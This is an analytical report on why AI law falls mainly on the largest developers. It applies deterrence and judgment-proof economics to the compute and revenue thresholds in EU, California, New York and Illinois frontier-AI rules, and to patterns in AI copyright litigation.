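# Selective enforcement and scale: why the law falls mainly on the largest AI developers, and what that does to safety

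## What the pattern is and why penalties fall unevenly

In AI law, selective enforcement means that lawsuits, regulatory action and statutory duties tend to fall on a handful of very large developers. Small companies, many foreign developers and those that publish their models for anyone to download face much less of it. Lawmakers intended part of this pattern. The rest comes from how courts and agencies work, and would persist even if every AI statute applied to everyone.

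In August 2026, for example, the White House showed AI companies a voluntary procedure for testing advanced models before release. The procedure covered closed models but not open ones, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. Open models did not yet match the capabilities of the top American ones, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) pointed out in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) soon relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

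### Some terms

Closed and open-weight models differ in who holds the weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that make up the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them and offers access through its own or licensed services, so it can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. A powerful open model is hard to recall once released, as PYMNTS notes, and users can remove its safeguards.

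A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. Lawmakers need a criterion that is easier to check than capability, and they often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. California counts a company as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Compute is only a proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it in advance.

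A developer's legal exposure is the total legal cost it can expect from its conduct: fines, damages, court orders and the expense of defending itself. Economists have best modelled the expected sanction, which is the probability that a developer is covered by the law, caught and successfully pursued, multiplied by the amount that can then be collected from it.

### Exempt, ignored or broke

The complaint that small developers escape penalties can mean three things. The law may exempt them, as when a legislature sets a size threshold and the duty doesn't apply to companies below it. The law may cover a small developer but go unenforced, because the agency lacks staff or can't work out who released the model. Or a court may award $100 million against a company that owns $2 million, and the company files for bankruptcy, so most of the award goes unpaid.

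People confuse these problems, though their remedies have little in common. Amending the statute ends an exemption, but it doesn't give an agency investigators, and neither a better statute nor a better agency enables a defendant without money to pay. Legal scholars have made a similar mistake. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, observe that the literature had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms, and they propose to distinguish injurers who aren't caught from injurers who can't pay.

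An exemption also differs from the other two because legislators voted for it. Nobody chose to make a judgment uncollectable, so nobody has to defend that result, but a legislator can defend an exemption, perhaps on the ground that small firms do little harm or that paperwork would put them out of business.

### Probability times punishment

The standard account of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an article from 1968. Becker set aside special theories of the criminal mind and assumed that a person breaks the law when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Suppose an offence brings in income Y, and the offender faces a probability p of conviction and a punishment worth f in money. The expected utility of the offence is

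p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. Raise either p or f and the offence becomes less attractive. For an offender who is neutral about risk, only the product of the two counts: a 10% chance of a $1 million fine deters exactly as much as a 50% chance of a $200,000 fine.

Becker concluded from this that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those caught. Catching offenders requires police, judges and juries, while a fine only transfers money. He thought English-speaking countries had tended toward something similar in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, with harsh sentences and low odds of capture.

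Offenders seem to respond more to the odds of conviction than to the size of the punishment, according to estimates Becker cited from state data on seven felonies, from larceny to homicide. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, suggest that for AI, too, money for monitoring and detection may do more than higher statutory penalties. But companies may respond differently from individual offenders. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats firms as typically risk-neutral, and in Becker's model certainty of punishment deters a risk-neutral firm no better than severity does. There is a separate reason, unrelated to attitudes to risk, to think certainty works better than severity against small developers.

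### Nobody pays more than they have

Becker's cheap policy works only if offenders can pay the enormous fine. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what happens when they can't. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. Someone with $30,000 loses $30,000 whether an accident brings $30,000 or $100,000 of liability, so they treat the two accidents the same. In the larger accident, the victims bear the other $70,000.

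In Shavell's model an injurer chooses how much care to take, at a cost of x, and care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). Society does best with the x that minimises

x + p(x) × L

where L is the harm. A risk-neutral injurer with assets y, smaller than L, minimises x + p(x) × y instead. Each bit of care saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer buys too little. Under strict liability, where an injurer pays for any harm it causes whether or not it was careless, Shavell proved that care is zero when assets are low enough and rises with assets from there.

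A judgment-proof injurer also takes up too many dangerous activities. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, a big company by ordinary standards, that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. Whether a company is judgment-proof depends on its assets relative to the harm it causes, so even the richest AI developer would qualify if the catastrophe were large enough.

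The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where an injurer pays only if it took less than proper care. Proper care then removes the liability, whereas under strict liability it only reduces the chance of having to pay. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this ranking depends on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort but no money. If care costs money, strict liability induces more care than negligence does. Much of the care an AI developer can take, such as testing, security and monitoring, costs money, so the choice between the two rules is less settled for AI than Shavell's paper alone would suggest.

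Insurance doesn't fill the gap by itself. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never have paid. Shavell found that risk-neutral injurers in this position buy no cover at all.

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) says that AI legal services often come from early-stage companies with limited funds, whose potential liability far exceeds their assets. It concludes that these companies probably don't take the full damage they might cause into account. This is a sensible inference from Shavell's theory, but the paper doesn't measure how careful the companies are.

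The limit that a company's assets place on what it can pay is also a separate reason to favour more certain penalties over larger ones. Once a fine exceeds everything the company owns, increasing it adds no deterrence, but increasing the chance of catching the company still can.

### The formula

Becker's probability and Shavell's cap fit into one line:

**Expected sanction = P(covered) × P(detected) × P(reached) × min(penalty, reachable assets)**

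Each probability is conditional on the ones before it.

*P(covered)* is the chance that the law applies to the developer and its conduct. It is usually 0 or 1, but coverage is less clear for a company that modifies someone else's model or whose training run is close to a threshold. It also differs from law to law. A developer below the threshold of a frontier-AI statute can still face claims under copyright, consumer protection and negligence law, and its total exposure is the sum across all the laws that apply.

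*P(detected)* is the chance that someone notices the breach and traces it to the developer. Some duties are easy to check from outside. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that there is a record of whether a company submitted a model for review. But it takes whistleblowers, audits or investigations to find out whether the company's internal safety practices match its public promises.

*P(reached)* is the chance that a regulator or claimant then brings a case and wins it. That requires an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction and, for regulatory duties, an agency with the authority, expertise and budget to act. Contracts can also reduce this chance, because many AI legal services limit their liability in their terms of service, and a customer has to overcome those terms before a claim is worth anything.

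The last term is the smaller of the penalty and the developer's reachable assets. Assets are reachable only if they are in countries where claimants can enforce a judgment, so a rich foreign developer that holds nothing in those countries counts the same as a poor one.

Because the terms multiply, the sanction is zero if any one of them is zero. The terms also tend to rise and fall together. A very large developer is above the thresholds, gets press coverage when something goes wrong, has offices where courts can enforce orders against it, and has money. A developer that rates a third as high on each of the four terms faces 1/81 of the sanction.

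### A worked example

In an illustrative case, two developers each cause $100 million of harm, and the penalty equals the harm. The large one has billions in assets and a 50% chance of being pursued successfully, so its expected penalty is 0.5 × $100 million, or $50 million. The small one has a 5% chance and can pay no more than the $2 million it has in assets, so its expected penalty is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000. The large developer's expected penalty is 500 times the small one's for the same harm. A factor of 10 comes from its higher chance of being pursued successfully, and a factor of 50 comes from the small developer's inability to pay the full penalty.

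Suppose both developers choose their precautions beforehand. Suppose also that the chance of the harm is 20% with no precautions, and that each $1 million spent on precautions halves it. A developer that considers only the expected sanction will spend another $1 million if that cuts the expected sanction by more than $1 million.

| Precautions | Chance of harm afterwards | Saving to society | Saving to the large developer | Saving to the small developer |
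|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 10% | $10 million | $5 million | $10,000 |
| Second $1 million | 5% | $5 million | $2.5 million | $5,000 |
| Third $1 million | 2.5% | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $2,500 |
| Fourth $1 million | 1.25% | $1.25 million | $625,000 | $1,250 |
| Fifth $1 million | 0.625% | $625,000 | $312,500 | $625 |

The best amount of precaution for society would cost $4 million. The large developer spends $3 million, even though it escapes penalties half the time. The small developer spends nothing, so its chance of causing harm stays at 20%, eight times the large developer's 2.5%.

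That was under strict liability. Under a negligence rule that sets proper care at $4 million, the large developer spends the full amount, because doing so frees it from liability, while spending only $3 million would leave it with another $1.25 million in expected liability. The small developer still spends nothing on care.

A court could also correct the large developer's incentives by doubling the award to $200 million, since half of that equals the harm. The matching award for the small developer would be $2 billion, but the victims would collect only $2 million. Better enforcement wouldn't correct the small developer's incentives either. Even with a 100% chance of successful pursuit, spending the first million on precautions would save it only $200,000, so it still wouldn't spend the money.

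The remedies Shavell considered either work before any harm occurs or reach beyond the injurer's own assets: compulsory insurance, minimum assets, liability for parent companies, direct safety regulation, and criminal penalties. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, cautions that such requirements can wrongly keep parties with few assets out of an activity. By Shavell's reasoning, direct regulation is most useful for parties too poor for liability to deter. But frontier-AI statutes impose their main safety duties only above a size threshold, so the developers with the least to lose in a lawsuit also have the fewest duties before any harm occurs.

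The arithmetic leaves out several factors. Companies also take precautions to keep customers and staff, or because the founders care. Trout argues that market forces reinforce liability for product accidents and small risks, but discipline companies least over catastrophes that harm people other than their customers. The cost of defending a lawsuit that the large developer could easily afford could put a company with $2 million out of business, even if it won. The small developer also faces the heavier sanction relative to its assets, since $100,000 is 5% of $2 million, while $50 million is 0.5% of, say, $10 billion. Its owners may well worry more, and that worry can keep a company from launching a product at all, but it doesn't make it worth spending $1 million on precautions to avoid a $100,000 sanction.

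### Size as a regulator

Two companies subject to the same statute can therefore face very different rules in practice. Size works like a regulation, though not one a legislature chose, because it determines how much safety spending the threat of legal penalties makes financially worthwhile. In the example, that amount is $3 million at one developer and nothing at the other.

Whether this is bad depends mostly on an assumption built into the example, that both developers can cause the same $100 million of harm.

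Under one hypothesis, that assumption is wrong and exposure falls where the risk is greatest. The most capable models take the most compute and money to train, so a new dangerous capability should appear first at the largest developers. Curl and Rozenshtein add that a concentrated industry has fewer companies to monitor, more capacity to comply and more reputation to lose, and that an error by one of many competitors is likely to do less damage than an error by a dominant one. If the small developer could do only $1 million of harm, its first $1 million of precautions would prevent $100,000 of expected loss, so the spending would not be worthwhile and the uneven sanctions would be roughly right.

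The opposing hypothesis is that legal exposure misses the places where risk can move. Curl and Rozenshtein also argue that where entry barriers are low, rules that bind only incumbents may shift activity to less scrupulous providers. They offer both arguments for lawmakers to consider but test neither. If an open-weight model reaches a dangerous capability a year after the closed ones, the $100 million harm will come from developers to whom the law gives no incentive to take precautions, and a court order won't be able to recall the released weights.

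Both can be true at different times. Risk may be concentrated among the largest developers in the month a capability first appears, then spread to others. It then matters how long the spread takes and whether legal pressure on the large developers speeds it up.

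## Compute and revenue thresholds in the law

Whether a frontier-AI law covers a developer depends on one or two thresholds. The European Union uses the amount of compute used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois also use compute, but they add a revenue threshold. A developer below the revenue threshold still has a few duties but is not subject to the fines.

### How the EU sorts models

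The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up with this year's amendments, shows this rule in Article 2. On paper, a Chinese laboratory that offers its model in Europe has the same duties as a French one.

The first threshold is 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Above it, the European Commission, which enforces the rules for these models, treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the model's provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

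A heavier set of duties begins at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". These are hard to measure, so the law presumes that any model trained with more than that amount of compute has them. The provider of such a model must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

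A provider can contest the presumption. Under Article 52, which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and if the Commission rejects the argument, the full duties apply.

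The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the size of the model and its dataset, its benchmark results, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A developer that stays below the threshold can therefore still face the heavier duties, though the Commission has to notice the model first.

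Publishers of open-weight models get a narrow exemption. If the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the weights and architecture are public, the provider doesn't have to write the technical documentation. It must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. A provider that makes money from the model loses the exemption, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Charging commercial users under a second licence counts as making money, and so does collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data is used only for security. The exemption also doesn't apply above the systemic-risk threshold. The most capable open models therefore have the same duties in Europe as closed ones, whereas the White House's voluntary testing procedure of August 2026 excluded open models.

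People who modify someone else's model mostly fall outside the rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then its duties cover only the modification. Modifiers often can't find out the original figure, in which case the cutoff for a systemic-risk model is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The one-third figure is only an indicator. The legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission decides case by case, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

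### What a 3% fine means

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

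| Provider's annual turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | 3% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €50 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €2 million | €15 million | 750% |

Article 101, which covers fines on providers of general-purpose models, has no lower cap for small firms. The Act does have one in Article 99(6), under which a small or medium-sized enterprise pays at most the *lower* of the percentage and the fixed amount, but Article 99 covers other breaches, such as those by companies that build or use high-risk AI systems. If Article 101 had the same rule, the firm with €2 million in turnover would face at most €60,000. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, extended several concessions to somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes. According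 to *EU AI Act penalties enforcement*, these concessions partly included the lower cap on fines.

Under Article 101, the Commission must consider proportionality when it sets a fine. The Court of Justice can reduce the fine, and one of seven times a company's turnover would be hard to defend there. Relief for a small provider is therefore discretionary. As in Shavell's model, a company with less than €15 million in assets also can't lose more than it has.

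The EU's rules depend much more on the model than on the company that develops it, so a start-up that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as Google. The American states took a different approach.

### California's two lines

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model above this threshold, and compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding the "large" category by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

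Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must not make false statements about catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Only large developers have the duties that bear most directly on safety. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

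The smaller developer's report must cover seven items, including the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it does not have to include a risk assessment.

The State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The section sets no penalty for other frontier developers, so one with $400 million in revenue that conceals a critical safety incident has broken the law but faces no fine under it. The attorney general might try California's general unfair-competition statute, which covers unlawful business practices, but that carries only $2,500 per violation.

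The penalties are small even for large developers. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of revenue for a company above the revenue threshold, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion in revenue. A company that cared only about the fine would not spend more than $1 million to avoid a violation. The law must therefore work mainly by putting the company's safety commitments on record, where employees, journalists and lawyers can compare them with what the company does.

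Revenue is a fairly good measure of whether a company can afford a compliance department, but it reveals little about how dangerous the company's models are. A laboratory that raises $2 billion from investors and sells nothing doesn't count as a large frontier developer, however powerful its model. The legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The compute threshold already does that, so the revenue threshold's added effect is to spare smaller companies at the frontier. The legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

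### How the bill shrank

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, and its penalties could reach 10% of the cost of that compute for a first offence and 30% for later ones. Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

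The bill that followed was confined to the largest models too, and legislators narrowed it further to meet opponents' concerns. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes:

- The revenue line rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
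- Models below the compute line dropped out altogether.
- The attorney general lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

In place of that last power, the California Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and advise the legislature. It took comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. Under the statute, the department is to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. A definition based on dangerous capabilities would do badly on all three, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. According to the committee's analysis, the department may recommend criteria based on capability, but compute and revenue fit the statute's preferences better.

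### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally used different criteria. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also covered some models that a developer derives from a frontier model by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* puts the threshold for these models at more than $5 million in compute costs.

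In 2026 New York brought the RAISE Act into line with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, which leaves $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The definition of a frontier model in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has no test for distilled models, so the amendment also removed the only provision in these state laws written for cheap copies of expensive models.

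The act also doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A cloud service that runs someone else's open-weight model for paying customers has no duties under the act. The act exempts universities in the state for their research.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Its main addition is an annual audit, starting in 2028. Each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor with expertise in frontier model safety, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's legislators had removed much the same requirement a year earlier.

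| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue line for "large" | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
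| Does that penalty apply to smaller frontier developers? | No | No | No |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The gap in California's penalty clause recurs in New York and Illinois because both states copied California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every frontier developer to report incidents within 72 hours but fines only the large developers that fail to do so. In New York and Illinois, large developers also split the regulator's costs among themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in all three states. If the thresholds are badly set, the mistake will therefore apply nationwide in practice.

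### Working out a model's compute

A developer, or an outsider with two published figures, can estimate training compute in one line:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the model's individual weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

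The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include an annex on estimates of compute based on a model's architecture. They also allow an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

Take Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

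6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU line and well under half of California's. (Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which means that only some of them, 37 billion, are active for any given token. The compute estimate counts only the active parameters. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, it comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model over the EU threshold.

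A more recent example is Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. It has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Moonshot trained the base model on 15.5 trillion tokens, then continued training on roughly 15 trillion more.

| Open-weight model | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
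| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | No | No |

The Kimi estimate leaves out reinforcement learning after the main training, so the true total is higher. It would have to be 70% higher than the estimate to reach the EU threshold.

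By the same arithmetic, a modifier will rarely become a provider. A third of Llama 3.1's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on 5.2 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, already a large job for a small company, uses about 1/5,000 of that. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less.

### Why lawmakers use compute anyway

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the best-known case for using compute as a trigger for regulation. More compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. Developers can also calculate compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it, for instance against records of chip use. The obvious alternatives come too late, because a regulator can count users only after release and can test capabilities only once a model exists.

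But Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy and want regulators to use it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny. What the developer has to do should then depend on the results of that scrutiny. The EU's system is fairly close to this, because a provider can argue that the stricter rules shouldn't apply to its model even though it is above the threshold, and the Commission can apply them to a model below it. The state laws have neither mechanism, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside them no matter what it can do.

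Compute can mislead in at least three ways.

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, performance that required 10^25 FLOP would require about 4 × 10^23 three years later. The full range gives 7 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^24, all below the EU threshold. Pinsent Masons quoted remarks that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, and that the EU should therefore adjust the threshold and add measures of capability.

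**Distillation transfers capability with little compute.** In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its reasoning model R1, to train much smaller models that other companies had published. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. The recitals to the EU AI Act count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but not the compute used to train the model that generates it.

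A developer can get better answers from the same weights by letting the model work on a problem for longer. That compute is used after training, and neither the EU nor the states count it. Developers also get more out of a given base model than they used to. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

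All three suggest that a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models over time. Whether the threshold should fall depends on which danger it is meant to catch. If the worry is an absolute ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, because models can reach that ability with less compute. If the worry is whatever the newest models can do that nobody has prepared for, it should rise with the frontier, so a single number can't address both worries. EU and California law each include a duty to keep the threshold up to date, but neither settles whether it should rise or fall.

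### How many models cross the lines

France and Germany pushed in 2025 to raise the EU's compute threshold and ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed itself, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The Commission describes the threshold as under review.

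Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each compute threshold. They projected how much compute the world would use for training each year, divided it among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in past years, and counted the models above each threshold. With 90% confidence, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. The number of new models exceeding each threshold also grows from year to year.

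In one analysis, a moving threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far catches a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Many developers no longer publish their figures, so much of that list is based on estimates. The forecast is also uncertain, because it assumes that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models much as they have, and a shift towards reinforcement learning or longer thinking could change that.

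These are counts of models, and one company can account for many of them. Even so, a fixed compute threshold should cover smaller companies each year, as chips get cheaper and more of them can afford 10^25 operations. The EU's rules would then become less selective without anyone amending them. In the three states, the same trend will bring more companies into the lower tier, but a company needs $500 million in revenue before it faces the safety duties or the fines.

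### Staying below the line

A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay under it. The best evidence comes from France, where a company that reaches 50 employees takes on extra duties, including a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) shows that French firms clustered just below 50 employees between 1995 and 2007, with far fewer just above.

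From the size of that pile-up and the gap beside it, they estimated that the rules cost a firm the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. In their main estimate, the rules cost the whole economy 3.4% of GDP, because productive firms stayed too small and wages didn't adjust. With fully flexible wages, the figure would have been 0.9%.

Askenazy and colleagues (2022) argued in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* that much of the clustering at 49 employees came from firms under-reporting their headcount rather than staying small. This matters for AI because developers also report their own training compute.

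No AI developer is publicly known to have cut short a training run or held down its revenue to stay below one of these thresholds. DeepSeek and Moonshot train with little compute, but US chip export restrictions and the wish to save money are enough to explain that. The incentive to stay below a threshold is also weaker than it was in France. A French firm with 49 employees gains little from hiring one more. A leading AI developer tends to use several times as much compute for each new generation of models, so it seldom finds itself just short of a threshold, and stopping there would mean selling a worse model to avoid some paperwork.

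It would be hard to tell if a developer deliberately kept a model under a threshold. The French study used records for a whole country's firms, while only a few dozen AI models are near the thresholds, and outside estimates of their compute can easily be off by a factor of two.

Lawmakers have openly moved the thresholds or faced open pressure to move them. France and Germany argued for a higher EU threshold on behalf of their companies. In California, the first draft of SB 53 would have put frontier developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million in the top tier, but amendments removed them from it without any change on their part.

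## Which developers are sued, and for what

Private parties bring most AI lawsuits in the United States, and the compute and revenue thresholds don't apply to these suits. An author whose books are in a training set can sue a two-person start-up or Google under the same copyright law. In practice, most defendants are large companies like Google.

### How lawyers choose a defendant

A copyright case against a large company can cost millions of dollars to litigate, and an author who can't prove a larger loss, or larger profits from the copying, can recover at most $150,000 for one work. Few authors would sue on those terms with their own money. They usually need a lawyer who works for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the case brings in, often a quarter to a third, and nothing if it fails. Since the lawyer also pays the costs along the way, taking a case is an investment. Its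 expected profit is

**fee share × chance of recovery × min(damages, assets) − cost of the case**

Suppose a lawyer would get 25% of any recovery, sees a 40% chance of winning and expects to spend $10 million. If the developer owes and can pay $1.5 billion, the expected fee is $150 million. If the developer has only $20 million, the expected fee is $2 million, so the lawyer would expect to lose $8 million and would turn the case down, however blatant the copying was. With these made-up figures, no lawyer would take a case on these terms against a developer with less than $100 million.

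So a lack of money protects a developer in two ways. It caps what the developer pays if it loses, which is the judgment-proof problem, and it makes a lawsuit less likely. In the formula for the expected sanction, a small last term also lowers *P(reached)*.

This protection lasts only while cases are expensive. Strike 3 Holdings, a producer of pornographic films, has filed thousands of near-identical suits against individuals who downloaded them, because each suit costs little and many end in a quick settlement. (It is also suing Meta.)

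Class actions make it practical to sue when each claim is too small to bring alone. A few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim, and the damages add up. A court has to agree that the claims are alike, so lawyers look for a single act that affected everyone in the same way. A company that downloaded a known list of pirated books is therefore a much better target than one whose chatbot gave thousands of people different bad advice.

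Large companies also tend to leave more evidence because they put so much in writing. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its employees under oath. In the authors' suit against Meta, discovery produced a message in which an engineer wrote that torrenting from a company laptop didn't feel right. A volunteer who assembled a dataset at home may have no such messages and has no employees to question.

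The court also needs jurisdiction over the defendant, which is easy to establish if the defendant's head office is in San Francisco. AI Law Wiki's *News AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) summarises a report covering 168 federal AI cases, 53 of which were in the Northern District of California.

The same plaintiffs and lawyers often file similar complaints against different companies. By January 2024, the Joseph Saveri Law Firm and the lawyer Matthew Butterick were leading five of the early copyright suits, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *List of Law Firms for Plaintiffs suing AI companies in copyright lawsuits* (2024). Two were against OpenAI, and the others were against Meta, Stability AI and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. More recently, Ted Entertainment, which makes YouTube shows, has sued Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Snap.

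### A count of the defendants

*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) shows 138 copyright suits as of 29 August 2026. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight more in November.

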